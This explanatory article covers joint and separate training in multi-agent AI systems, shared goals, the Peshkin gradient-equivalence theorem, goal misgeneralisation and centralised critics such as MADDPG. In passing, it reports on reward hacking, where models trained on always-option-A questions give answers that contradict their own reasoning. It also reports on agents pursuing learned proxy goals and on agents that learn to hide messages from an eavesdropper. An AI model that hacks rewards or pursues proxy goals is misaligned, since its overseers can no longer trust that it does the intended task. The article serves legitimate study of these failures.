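# Joint Training, Separate Training and Shared Goals in Multi-Agent AI Systems

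## What does it mean to train a system as one, and for its parts to share a goal?

A multi-agent AI system consists of several AI programs, or agents, that work on the same task. Each agent takes in its own information and chooses its own actions. Many recent systems run on large language models, and they often have one agent, the orchestrator, that divides the task and hands the pieces to sub-agents. These sub-agents may not exist until the orchestrator creates them during the task. *SwarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for orchestrators, adopts a definition in which each sub-agent can have its own role, underlying model, tools and context.

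Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system in which a lead agent reads the user's question, draws up a plan and starts three to five sub-agents, which search the web in parallel and report back. In an early version, the lead agent gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

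It is harder than it looks to say whether the four programs in that system are one agent or four. The user asked one question and received one answer, but the engineers who watched the system at work saw three searchers that had no contact with each other. How the system was built also matters. Developers can train all four programs together on a single score for the final answer, or they can connect models that have already been trained. How the programs were trained, whether they form one agent, and whether they share a goal are separate questions, and distinguishing them takes some vocabulary from machine learning and game theory.

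### Policies, rewards and gradients

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which an agent turns what it observes into actions. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, treat the language model as the policy. Its actions are text and calls to tools such as a search engine. A reward is a number that rates what happened. In their formulation, an agent receives a reward for completing the task and may also receive rewards for progress at individual steps. Otherwise, the reward is zero.

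The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole attempt, in which later rewards usually count for less. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network's weights, written $\theta$, so as to raise the expected return:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\Big]$$

Here $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less later rewards count. $J$ is the training objective, the quantity that training is meant to raise. A loss is a quantity that training lowers, in this case $-J$. The gradient of $J$ gives, for each weight, how much $J$ would change if that weight changed slightly. A gradient step moves all the weights slightly in the direction that raises $J$. REINFORCE, the oldest method, estimates that direction from several answers produced by the model. The update makes the answers that scored above a baseline more probable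 and the rest less probable. If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 1 and the baseline is 0.5, the first and last become more probable and the other two less probable.

The reward is used only in this step. For this reason, Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, separates the learning algorithm from the agent. The algorithm uses rewards to evaluate policies, but the agents' policies do not take the reward as an input, so the agents can keep acting where there are no rewards. The reward is therefore part of how an agent was trained, and one has to examine the trained agent to find out what it pursues.

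### Games in which everyone receives the same payoff

When several agents act, the result depends on all their actions, and game theory studies such situations. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only its own. In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) define a common-payoff game as one in which all players always receive the same payoff, so that $u_i(a)=u_j(a)$ for every combination of actions $a$ and every pair of players $i$ and $j$.

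Their example has two self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The common payoff is 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same group. There is an equilibrium in which one taxi takes the home group and the other takes the work group, and another in which they swap. If each taxi instead tosses a fair coin, the four combinations are equally likely and the average payoff is (1 + 2 + 2 + 1)/4 = 1.5. This is also an equilibrium, because every choice yields an average of 1.5 against a partner that tosses a coin. A common payoff therefore removes any conflict of interest, but the taxis can still be in an equilibrium where they serve the same group half of the time. The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner had pointed out in 1972 that the best combination is always a Nash equilibrium, but this example shows that a Nash equilibrium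 is not always the best combination.

Marschak and Radner founded team theory, from which the common-payoff game descends. Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, introduced the team as "a particularly simple form of organization". Radner (2018), in an entry for *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, defines it as a number of decision-makers with common interests and beliefs who control different decisions and may have different information. He places team theory between the theory of individual decisions and the theory of games. Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, describes the members' task as choosing rules for observing, communicating and deciding that maximise the team's payoff. Team theory assumes a common goal and works out what the members should do given that goal. Machine learning adopted the mathematics, but a developer who gives several networks the same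 reward cannot assume from that alone that they share a goal.

Team problems in their basic form are static: everyone decides once. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* accordingly presents them as a simplification of problems that unfold over time. The standard form of the latter is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In Amato's definition it has the following parts:

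- a set of agents, each with its own set of actions;
- a set of states in which the world can be, and the probability of passing from one state to another under each joint action (one action from every agent);
- one reward function $R(s,\mathbf{a})$, which depends on the state $s$ and the joint action $\mathbf{a}$;
- a set of observations for each agent, and the probability of each observation;
- a horizon, after which the process ends, or a discount factor.

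At every step each agent $i$ picks an action $a_i$ on the strength of its own history $h_i$, the record of what it has done and seen so far. The world changes, each agent receives its own new observation, and the team receives one reward. A solution is a set of policies, one for each agent, which together give

$$\pi(\mathbf{a}\mid\mathbf{h})=\prod_i \pi_i(a_i\mid h_i)$$

The product means that each agent chooses without access to the others' histories or present choices. A central controller would instead choose all the agents' actions together, based on all their histories. Even when the agents share a reward, their separate views make the best policy much harder to find. In the worst case, the computation required grows essentially exponentially for a single agent with a partial view, and doubly exponentially for several.

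The research system described at the beginning fits this definition fairly well. The contents of each model's context window serve as its history, and a grade for the final answer could serve as the team's reward. However, the definition fixes the set of agents in advance, while an orchestrator creates them as it runs. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) extends the Dec-POMDP to allow for this by adding actions that start and remove agents.

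### Four choices inside "joint training"

The Dec-POMDP does not specify how the agents should learn their policies. The term "joint training" covers at least four decisions, each of which a developer can make separately.

The agents in a system may all receive the same reward, or each may receive its own. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) sorts multi-agent problems on this basis into cooperative ones, with a common reward; competitive ones, in which the rewards sum to zero; and mixed ones. It also describes a variant in which every agent has a private reward and the aim is to raise the average. That average measures the success of the whole system, though no single agent receives it as its reward.

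Whether the agents learn at the same time is a separate question. If they do, each agent's environment keeps changing, because it includes other agents whose policies are also changing. The alternative is to hold some agents fixed while others learn. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, describes training an orchestrator with sub-agents that were frozen at earlier stages of training. The Kimi team gives two reasons: learning at the same time is unstable, and the final answer alone is a poor basis for assigning credit, since a sub-agent may do faulty work when the answer is correct or good work when it is wrong.

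Several agents can run on one set of weights, called a shared policy, or each can have its own. Emmons and colleagues note that agents with a shared policy do not necessarily behave identically, because what each one does depends on its situation. Joint training also does not require shared weights. In *Multi-Agent Deep Research* (2025), the main agent and the sub-agents are distinct language models on separate servers. The main agent's server writes its rewards to a common database, and the sub-agents' server reads them to compute rewards for its own model.

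The last choice is whether gradients pass between agents. If one network passes its output to the next as continuous values, backpropagation can use the second network's error to adjust the first network's weights. In *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, only rewards cross from one server to the other, and each model takes gradient steps on its own weights. *Kimi K2.5* likewise treats the sub-agents' outputs as observations, not as "differentiable decision points". Agents can still share an objective without passing gradients to each other, because with a common reward their separate gradients can add up to exactly the joint gradient.

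The table places six common arrangements on these choices. The entries describe the usual case, and there are exceptions to several of them.

| Arrangement | Reward | Learning | Weights | Gradients between agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One central controller | One | All at once | One network | Yes, inside the network |
| Centralised training, separate execution | Usually the same | All at once | Shared or separate | Depends on the method |
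| Independent learners on one reward | The same | All at once | Separate | No |
| Independent learners on their own rewards | Different | All at once | Separate | No |
| One part learns, the others stay frozen | Only the learning part receives one | One part at a time | Usually separate | No |
| Parts learn apart and meet later | Each its own, perhaps alike | Apart | Separate, or copies of one model | No |

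A central controller is effectively a single agent, and Amato notes that any method for training one agent will train it. The difficulty is that the number of joint actions grows quickly as agents are added. Three agents with ten actions each have a thousand joint actions, and each additional agent multiplies that number by ten. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, nevertheless controls all its units this way.

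Centralised training with separate execution is the most common arrangement in cooperative research. The learning procedure may use information that the agents will not have during execution. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) gives network parameters, the other agents' policies and joint estimates of value as examples. In one large family of methods, each agent has a separate policy, and a central critic guides the updates to all of them. The critic is a network that estimates the expected return for the whole team. After training, the critic is no longer used and each agent acts on its own history.

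Independent learners train without such help. Each one updates only its own policy, from its own experience, and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Two groups of independent learners can run identical code and differ only in whether each agent receives the team's reward or its own at each step, which is why they take up two rows.

The arrangement with frozen parts, one of the two at the bottom of the table, is used in current work on language models. Like *Kimi K2.5*, *E$^3$-Orch* (2026) updates only the orchestrator. An orchestrator's reward can include more than the team's success, and the objective in *E$^3$-Orch* adds a penalty for execution cost and a term for whether the plans are well formed. Outsiders cannot tell which arrangement most commercial products use. Zhang, whose survey runs to May 2026, considers Kimi the clearest public case of a trained orchestrator.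 The public documents on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code describe how parallel agents run but do not disclose whether coordination was a training target.

### Three senses of a shared goal

Suppose a developer did publish everything, and the system belonged in the third row, with one reward for all. Whether its parts share a goal would still depend on what "share a goal" means. It can mean that they have the same training objective, which is trivially true here because the updates of every part raise the same quantity. It can mean that they have the same learned goal, meaning they pursue the same outcome after training, in situations that training did not contain. People also say that a group shares a goal when its behaviour is coordinated and its members' actions fit together. Three invented cases show how each of these can hold while the other two fail.

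A searcher and an editor might be trained together to write reports, with one team reward whenever a grader accepts a report. Suppose the accepted reports happened to be short and to have many references. The searcher learned to keep adding references and the editor learned to cut. Both habits earned the reward, so training corrected neither. A third agent might have learned to do almost nothing, because it would have received the team reward anyway. If the pair then gets a question with only two good sources, the searcher adds irrelevant ones, the editor deletes them, and the searcher puts them back. The two agents had the same training objective but learned different goals, so their behaviour conflicts.

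In the second case, the two taxis come from different companies. One company rewarded its taxi for the number of passengers delivered, the other for short waits at the kerb. Suppose that both taxis nevertheless came to pursue the same goal, that everybody gets a ride. On their first morning in the same town, both drive to the home group. The goal doesn't determine which taxi should go where, and the taxis have no shared history that could have settled it. An agent can fully share a goal with a stranger and still have to work out how to coordinate, which Du and colleagues treat as a research problem in its own right.

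In the third case, two rival firms run delivery robots in the same corridor. Each firm trained its robot separately, on its own parcels, and each robot pursues only its own deliveries. Both robots keep to the right. Neither would gain by switching sides while the other keeps right, so the habit is a Nash equilibrium. The traffic looks as smooth as if one controller had planned it, though the robots have no common training objective and no common goal.

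Each sense requires different evidence. Anyone who has the code can read the training objective in it, and coordination is visible in the logs. A learned goal can be identified only by testing the trained agents in a situation where goals that earned the same reward in training lead to different actions, as in the example of the question with two good sources. The engineers' observations of Anthropic's early research system showed that the sub-agents divided the work badly, but not whether the three searchers had the same goal. The agents could have duplicated searches in the same way whether they all pursued the best possible answer for the user or each pursued only the completion of its own task.

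## If every part is trained on one loss, can a part have an objective of its own?

There is a short argument that a jointly trained system cannot contain a part with an objective of its own. It runs as follows:

- The whole system has one loss.
- Every training step moves every parameter in the direction that reduces this loss.
- Nothing in training therefore pushes a part towards anything else, so no part has a separate objective.
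- A system whose parts have no separate objectives is one agent.

Most people would accept that the parts of a single neural network have no separate objectives, so that the third layer of an image classifier, for example, doesn't have different aims from the fourth. A team of agents with a common reward can behave exactly like a single network in how its parameters change, although it looks less like one thing because each agent can have its own weights and observes only its own part of the situation.

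### Separate updates that add up to one

*Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* (Peshkin, Kim and colleagues, 2000) compares two ways of training agents that have separate policies and a common reward. In the first, a single learner holds all the weights and adjusts them to raise the team's expected return. In the second, each agent runs REINFORCE on its own weights, using only its own observations, its own actions and the team's reward. The paper's first theorem is that both procedures make the same updates.

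The proof is short. Write $\tau$ for a complete attempt at the task, $R(\tau)$ for the team's return from it, and $\theta_k$ for the weights of agent $k$. The expected return is an average over all the ways in which an attempt can go:

$$V(\theta)=\sum_\tau \Pr(\tau\mid\theta)\,R(\tau)$$

The weights affect the probabilities here but not the returns. The derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, which gives

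$$\nabla V=\mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla\log\Pr(\tau\mid\theta)\big]$$

A learner can estimate this by making many attempts and averaging the quantity in brackets. The probability of an attempt is a product. Some of its factors describe how the world responds, and these contain no weights. The others are the probabilities of the agents' joint actions. When the policies are separate, the probability of a joint action is itself a product with one factor for each agent, and the logarithm turns it into a sum:

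$$\log\pi(\mathbf{a}\mid\mathbf{h})=\sum_i\log\pi_i(a_i\mid h_i;\theta_i)$$

Suppose that two agents chose their actions with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8. The joint probability is 0.4, and its logarithm, −0.916, is the sum of −0.693 and −0.223. A change in the second agent's weights alters only the second number. Differentiating with respect to one agent's weights therefore removes every other agent's term:

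$$\nabla_{\theta_k}V=\mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t\nabla_{\theta_k}\log\pi_k(a_{k,t}\mid h_{k,t})\Big]$$

Agent $k$ has access to every term on the right-hand side, and the expression is the same one REINFORCE computes when agent $k$ runs it alone. Together, the agents take the same step a single learner would have taken, without needing any information about each other's choices.

The result holds only if the agents receive the same reward, learn simultaneously, and learn from the same attempts. Developers often give up one of these conditions. When the Kimi team froze its sub-agents and trained only the orchestrator, each update followed the orchestrator's share of the joint gradient, and the sub-agents stayed as earlier training had left them. An agent that learns from attempts its partner made with an older policy averages over situations the current team no longer produces. Many methods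 also replace the actual return with a critic's estimate. If each agent has a separate critic, the estimates for the same moment can differ, so one agent may make an outcome more likely while its partner makes it less likely.

Unequal step sizes are less of a problem. If agent $k$ multiplies its gradient by a positive number $\alpha_k$, a small step changes the team's return by about $\sum_k\alpha_k\lVert\nabla_{\theta_k}V\rVert^2$, which is never negative. So the claim that every parameter moves to reduce one loss holds exactly under the theorem's conditions and can hold approximately under somewhat looser ones.

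### One loss and half the payoff

The theorem is about the updates, not the policies they eventually produce. Peshkin and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small game from the computer scientist Craig Boutilier. The first of two agents chooses between a safe branch, which gives the team a reward of 5, and a risky one. On the risky branch, each agent picks action $a$ or $b$, and the team gains 10 if their choices match and loses 10 if they don't.

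Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities with which the first and second agents pick $a$. They match with probability $pq+(1-p)(1-q)$, and the risky branch is worth

$$10(2p-1)(2q-1)$$

If $q$ is 0.6, the first agent's best choice on the risky branch is always $a$, which yields 2. If $q$ is 0.9, the same choice yields 8. The risky branch beats the safe one only when $q$ is above 0.75 or below 0.25. Between those values, the first agent is right to stay on the safe branch, and the team gets 5 when it could have had 10.

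The second agent could end this by becoming predictable, but has no incentive to. If the first agent takes the risky branch with probability $s$, the team's expected payoff is $5(1-s)+10s(2p-1)(2q-1)$, and its derivative with respect to $q$ is $20s(2p-1)$. At $s=0$ the derivative is zero because the second agent's behaviour doesn't affect the payoff, so gradient training does not change its policy. The two agents have identical interests, and each one's policy is a best response to the other's.

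In the experiment, the agents did escape the trap. Peshkin and colleagues computed each action's probability with a softmax, which never gives exactly 0 or 1, so the first agent still occasionally tried the risky branch and the second kept receiving a weak signal. In a sample run the agents initially moved towards the safe branch, but all ten runs ended close to 10. The trap is an equilibrium, but in this small game it only slowed learning. How long a larger team would stay in such a trap depends on how often its agents still try the risky option.

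Their other two theorems relate such resting points to Nash equilibria more generally. The gradient is zero at a strict equilibrium, where any change by one agent lowers the payoff, though this may not hold at the edges of the parameter space. Gradient ascent can also stop at a point that is not an equilibrium, where one agent could raise the payoff by changing its policy a great deal, but every small step towards the better policy lowers it.

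Separate policies also limit what the team can do. In another of their examples, one controller picks the drink for a meal and another picks the food. The example assumes that the best diet is milk with cereal 90% of the time and vodka with pickles the other 10%. A central controller can follow this diet. Two controllers that randomise separately in the same proportions will serve milk with cereal 81% of the time and vodka with pickles 1% of the time. The remaining 18% of meals will be vodka with cereal or milk with pickles. A random signal visible to both controllers would solve the problem, but training on the common reward cannot produce one. The equivalence in the first theorem is therefore with a single learner that must also keep the policies separate, not with a central controller that chooses all the actions together.

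Sharing weights can lower the best payoff that agents can reach. In the taxi game, let $p$ and $q$ be the two taxis' probabilities of driving to work, so that the expected payoff is $1+p+q-2pq$. If both taxis run one policy and observe the same thing, then $p=q$, and their best expected payoff is 1.5, which they get by each tossing a coin. With separate weights, they can improve on this through small changes. If one taxi raises its probability from one half by $d$ and the other lowers its own by $d$, the payoff becomes $1.5+2d^2$, and further steps in the same directions lead to 2. A developer who wants to keep the shared policy can give one taxi the number 1 as an input and the other the number 2, so that the same weights can produce different choices.

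Emmons and colleagues show that in a symmetric common-payoff game, every local optimum among shared policies is also a Nash equilibrium. They also describe a game in which ten robots receive 1 if all of them play $a$, and slightly more than 1 if exactly one plays $b$ while the rest play $c$. Robots with identical policies can attempt the second arrangement only by randomising, which succeeds at most about 39% of the time, so it is better for all of them to play $a$.

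All these teams have a single training objective and no conflict of interest, but several do worse than one decision-maker would in their place. Inferring "one agent" from "no separate objectives" therefore already needs more support than the argument provides.

### When is there a single objective?

The argument also assumes that the system has one loss, but developers sometimes train parts together without a single shared loss. A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a generator that produces images and a discriminator that tries to tell them from real ones. They train in the same run on data they produce together, and the generator's gradient passes through the discriminator. But the discriminator's loss falls when it identifies the generated images, while the generator's loss falls when the discriminator mistakes them for real ones. *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*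 (Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues, 2018) lists GANs among a growing number of models that do not optimise a single objective.

They also give a way to check. Let part $i$ have weights $w_i$ and loss $\ell_i$. The combined update follows the vector

$$\xi(w)=(\nabla_{w_1}\ell_1,\ldots,\nabla_{w_n}\ell_n)$$

with its sign reversed. The question is whether $\xi$ is the gradient of some single function $\phi$. If it is, the order of differentiation does not matter, so the matrix of derivatives of $\xi$ must be symmetric. If the matrix is symmetric for all values of the weights, such a function exists. For two parts with one weight each, $x$ and $y$, the condition is

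$$\frac{\partial^2\ell_1}{\partial x\,\partial y}=\frac{\partial^2\ell_2}{\partial x\,\partial y}$$

A common loss always passes this test, because then $\ell_1=\ell_2$. The opposed losses $\ell_1=xy$ and $\ell_2=-xy$ fail, because their mixed second derivatives are 1 and −1. If both parts take very small steps downhill on their own losses, the point $(x,y)$ circles the origin at a constant distance and never settles. Without a single objective, there is also no obvious measure of progress, which Balduzzi and colleagues identify as a practical difficulty with such systems.

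Passing the test does not show that the parts share a goal. In another of their examples, the losses are $\ell_1=x^2+y^2$ and $\ell_2=-(x^2+y^2)$, so whatever one part gains, the other loses. Both mixed derivatives are still zero, and the updates are those of plain gradient descent on the single function $\phi=x^2-y^2$. That function is neither part's loss, and neither part is guaranteed to gain when it falls.

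The same point holds when the parts don't conflict. If we add together the losses of an unrelated chess program and translation program, every parameter in both is trained to reduce one total. The updates are the same as before, because neither program's weights affect the other's loss. The argument's claims about losses and parameters are all true of this pair, but nobody would conclude that it is one agent. Having a single loss is a matter of how the training problem is written down. It begins to connect the parts only when each part's contribution to the loss depends on what the others do.

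### What the loss leaves open

If the parts depend on each other and share a reward, the argument goes, training pushes no part towards another objective, and so no part has one. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) separates these two claims by distinguishing what a system has been optimised to do from what it optimises for. A bottle cap holds water in because a designer chose its shape for that purpose, but the cap is not optimising anything.

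A trained network might have an objective of its own. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* calls a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well by some objective represented inside it. If training produces such a network, the base objective is the one it was trained on, usually the expected return, and the mesa-objective is the one it uses to select plans. Training evaluates weights only by what the network does on the training data, and several mesa-objectives can lead to the same behaviour there. The trained network acts without the reward, so it will follow its mesa-objective in any situation where that differs from the base objective.

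Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to find doors in a maze where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and red furniture, the agent might go to either. If it goes to the furniture, they call it pseudo-aligned, meaning that its learned objective agrees with the training objective on past data but not elsewhere. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a lemma of the same form. If a training environment is ambiguous between the intended objective and a substantially different one, training may produce an agent that pursues the unintended objective in new situations.

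A part's goal can differ from the training loss that produced it, and in that sense be the part's own. Hubinger and colleagues compare this with evolution, which selected people for reproductive success, although people sometimes decide not to have children.

They also warn that "mesa-optimiser" means the trained network as a whole, not a subsystem or subagent inside it. In a team of agents with separate weights, their argument therefore applies to each agent's network. Whether present-day networks search in the required sense is a separate question, and the experiments on goal misgeneralisation do not depend on the answer. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines this failure by behaviour. The system keeps the abilities it would need for the intended goal, but in a new setting it fails to pursue that goal and acts consistently with some other goal.

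The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs from left to right past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right and was the only source of reward. When they then placed the coin at random, the agents still avoided obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The coin is often on the way, so an agent can pick it up without pursuing it. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later run of the experiment in which a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. This small difference may only reflect the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

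The reward in these experiments was correct in every level, but the training levels did not distinguish "get the coin" from "go right". When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in just 2% of the training levels, the agents pursued it far more reliably. This partly supports the original argument. Training on one objective does remove goals that conflict with it, provided that the conflict shows up during training and lowers the reward.

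Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, built a counterpart for language models. They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and used reinforcement learning to train ten models of different sizes on versions where the right answer was always option A. Then they shuffled the options. For one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, and the share of A answers rose from 26% to 94%. Some of the larger Qwen models kept most of their accuracy under the same training.

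The more interesting result is that the models' written reasoning sometimes contradicted the option they then chose. One model correctly worked out that one juice box costs $2 more than another, which was option D, but answered A. For a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, a strict check on the numbers found this kind of mismatch in 19% of test items, while another language model judged it present in 66%. The same weights produced both the reasoning and the choice, and they were trained on one reward. The experiment shows that steps inside a single network can conflict under one reward. Calling the reasoning and the choice two agents would be an exaggeration, however, because the reward did not depend on the reasoning and "always choose A" is a very limited goal.

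A small calculation helps explain why the reward does not prevent this. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, treat a model as a mixture of fixed policies with adjustable weights $w_i$, and write $r_i$ for the reward that policy $i$ earns on the training tasks. The objective is $J=\sum_i w_i r_i$. If a softmax formula with scores $\eta_i$ sets the weights, the gradient is

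$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\eta_i}=w_i(r_i-J)$$

Training raises the score of a policy that earns more than the current average and lowers the scores of the others. These changes do not depend on what a policy does outside the training tasks. If two policies tie for the best reward, the score of the one that already has more weight rises more, so its lead grows. If "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward, the outcome therefore depends on which of them the network was closer to when training began.

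Barzdukas and colleagues tested this by first training a small Gemma model to answer as one of two characters. "Alice" answered questions labeled A and refused those labeled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions labeled A only, rewarding correct answers. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on questions labeled A and fell from 0.40 to zero on the same questions labeled B. Because the researchers trained both characters into the model, the experiment demonstrates a mechanism but doesn't estimate how often it operates in ordinary models.

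### A part that learns a proxy for its role

An agent in a team usually has a role, such as finding sources, checking drafts or dividing up the work. The team's reward depends only indirectly on how well the agent performs that role, so the agent could learn any of many proxy objectives.

An experiment by Langosco and colleagues resembles the case of an agent whose job is an intermediate step. Their agent moved through a maze with keys and chests. It was rewarded for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, though it could not use half of them. A search agent that learned to gather sources in a team where they were always scarce might likewise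 keep gathering them when the writer already has enough.

The proxy can also involve another agent. Shah and colleagues describe a simulated world in which an agent had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order. In training, an expert partner that knew the order was often present, and following it was an efficient way to learn. The agent earned reward only for its own visits to the correct spheres, not for following the expert. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it anyway and did far worse than a random policy, even though it could observe the negative rewards it received. It had learned to follow its partner, which had worked in training because the partner knew the correct order.

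The same could happen in a jointly trained team of language models. Suppose a checker is trained with one drafter, on a team reward, to stop faulty drafts. If the faulty drafts happen to be exactly the ones that lack a summary, the rules "stop drafts that have no summary" and "stop faulty drafts" lead to the same decisions in every training attempt. The checker's gradient, which by Peshkin and colleagues' theorem is its share of the joint gradient, then cannot favour either rule based on reward. To find out which rule the checker learned, one would need to pair it with a different drafter, whose faulty drafts sometimes have a summary. If it learned the summary rule, it would let those drafts through.

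Langosco and colleagues found a related mismatch inside a single agent. Their CoinRun agents combined an actor, which chose the moves, with a critic, which estimated future reward. In a test level whose end wall the agent could walk through, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had always been, but the actor went through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The actor had learned something like "move right" and the critic something like "get to the wall". This is not a pure case of one loss, because a critic's loss measures its prediction error and an actor's does not. But both had learned from the same reward in the same levels, and they still ended up with different proxies for getting the coin.

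Each part of a language-model team has also been through earlier training, and may keep goals from it. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular shape and colour in mazes. Most of these agents went through a second stage with a different target object. They were then offered pairs of objects, which none of them had faced in training. In about 90% of the held-out pairs, a single score per object correctly predicted which one an agent would reach more often. Preferences from the first stage also survived the second, even for features that the second target did not have. The agents were small and worked alone in a toy setting, so the result does not transfer directly to teams. If it did, a final round of joint training on a team reward would add to the goals that the parts had acquired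 separately, without necessarily replacing them.

The usual remedy is more varied training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes a more targeted version. Ordinary training maximises average reward, so it can neglect rare situations in which a proxy fails. The paper instead proposes training the agent to minimise its largest regret across situations, where regret is the gap between the reward the agent could have earned and the reward it did earn. It proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises average reward, but not under the regret objective. In its grid-world tests, existing regret-based methods were more robust than standard training, but they did not always find the policy that minimises the largest regret.

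A team's training also needs to vary the behaviour of the other agents, and agents that always train together encounter little of that variety. It is hard to say how often parts go wrong in this way. Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples are weak evidence of how likely it is in practice.

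## Does centralised training change what agents aim at?

In centralised training, a single learning procedure collects every agent's observations and actions and uses them to guide all the agents' updates. The term refers to the information used in the updates, not the quantity they increase, so centralised training doesn't necessarily train a team as one, even though it looks like the clearest case of doing so.

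### A critic that exists only during training

The usual method trains a central critic alongside the agents' policies, which researchers also call actors. Training repeats three steps:

1. The agents attempt the task, usually in a simulator. Each policy chooses actions from its own agent's history, while the training program records all observations, actions and rewards.
2. The critic takes in all the agents' observations and actions at one moment and outputs $Q$, an estimate of the return still to come. The program compares $Q$ with $r+\gamma Q'$, where $r$ is the reward that followed and $Q'$ is the estimate for the next moment. It then adjusts the critic to reduce the difference.
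3. The program updates each policy, using the critic's estimates in place of the actual return. Actions with higher estimates become more probable.

Suppose the critic's estimate is 4, the next reward is 1, its estimate for the next moment is 5 and the discount factor is 0.9. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, so the current estimate rises towards it. When the developer discards the critic after training, the policies work as before, because they never had access to its inputs.

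The extra inputs help the critic because the agents' policies keep changing during training, but a given joint action still has the same likely results. The policies affect the next state only through the actions they produce.

### Opposed rewards in one training run

Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, gave that argument as a main reason for their method, MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient). In MADDPG, each agent has a central critic of its own. For policies that choose at random among actions, agent $i$ follows the gradient

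$$\nabla_{\theta_i}J_i=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i(a_i\mid o_i)\,Q_i(\mathbf{x},a_1,\ldots,a_N)\big]$$

Here $o_i$ is what agent $i$ observes, and $\mathbf{x}$ contains the observations of all $N$ agents. The policy $\pi_i$ receives only the first, while the critic $Q_i$ receives the second and everybody's actions. Each critic learns from the target

$$y_i=r_i+\gamma\,Q_i'(\mathbf{x}',a_1',\ldots,a_N')$$

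in which the primes mark the next moment. The agent's reward $r_i$ is the only part of this procedure that determines what the agent is trained for. If every agent has the same $r_i$, they are a team. If $r_2=-r_1$, two agents are opponents, and the rest of the algorithm stays the same. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* accordingly replaces the separate critics with a single shared one when it adapts MADDPG to teams.

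Lowe and colleagues tested both kinds of situation. In their predator-prey task, slow predators chase a faster prey, and collisions reward the predators and penalise the prey. During training, each side's critics receive the other side's observations and actions. Predators trained with MADDPG, which uses these central critics, caught prey trained with DDPG, an otherwise similar method without them, 16.1 times per episode. DDPG predators caught MADDPG prey 10.3 times. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from better chasing and how much from better escaping, but the two sides' interests stayed directly opposed in both pairings.

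In another task, an agent called Alice has to send a second agent, Bob, a message that a third agent, Eve, cannot reconstruct even though she observes the channel. Alice and Bob share a random key, and they lose reward when Eve reconstructs the message. Only when trained with MADDPG did Alice learn to encode the message well enough that Eve did little better than chance. Training with access to every agent's observations can therefore produce agents that hide information from one another.

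The critics can be trained without the other agents' actual policies. In a further experiment, Lowe and colleagues had each agent learn a model of the others from their actions, and used these models to compute the critics' targets. The models were imperfect, but in the task tested, the agents succeeded as often as with the true policies.

In that cooperative task, central critics changed what the agents learned even though the reward was the same. A speaker knows the colour of the landmark that a listener has to reach, while the listener can see the landmarks but does not know which one is the target. With MADDPG, the agents learned to communicate, and the listener reached the target 84% of the time. With several standard methods, the listener learned to ignore the speaker and move to the middle of the landmarks.

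### What the central critic adds to the updates

Results like this encouraged the view that central critics make agents more cooperative. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) tested that view for teams with a common reward. It compared one critic given all agents' histories and actions with separate critics each given only one agent's. Its first theorem is that once the critics have learned accurate values, both arrangements give the policies the same gradient on average.

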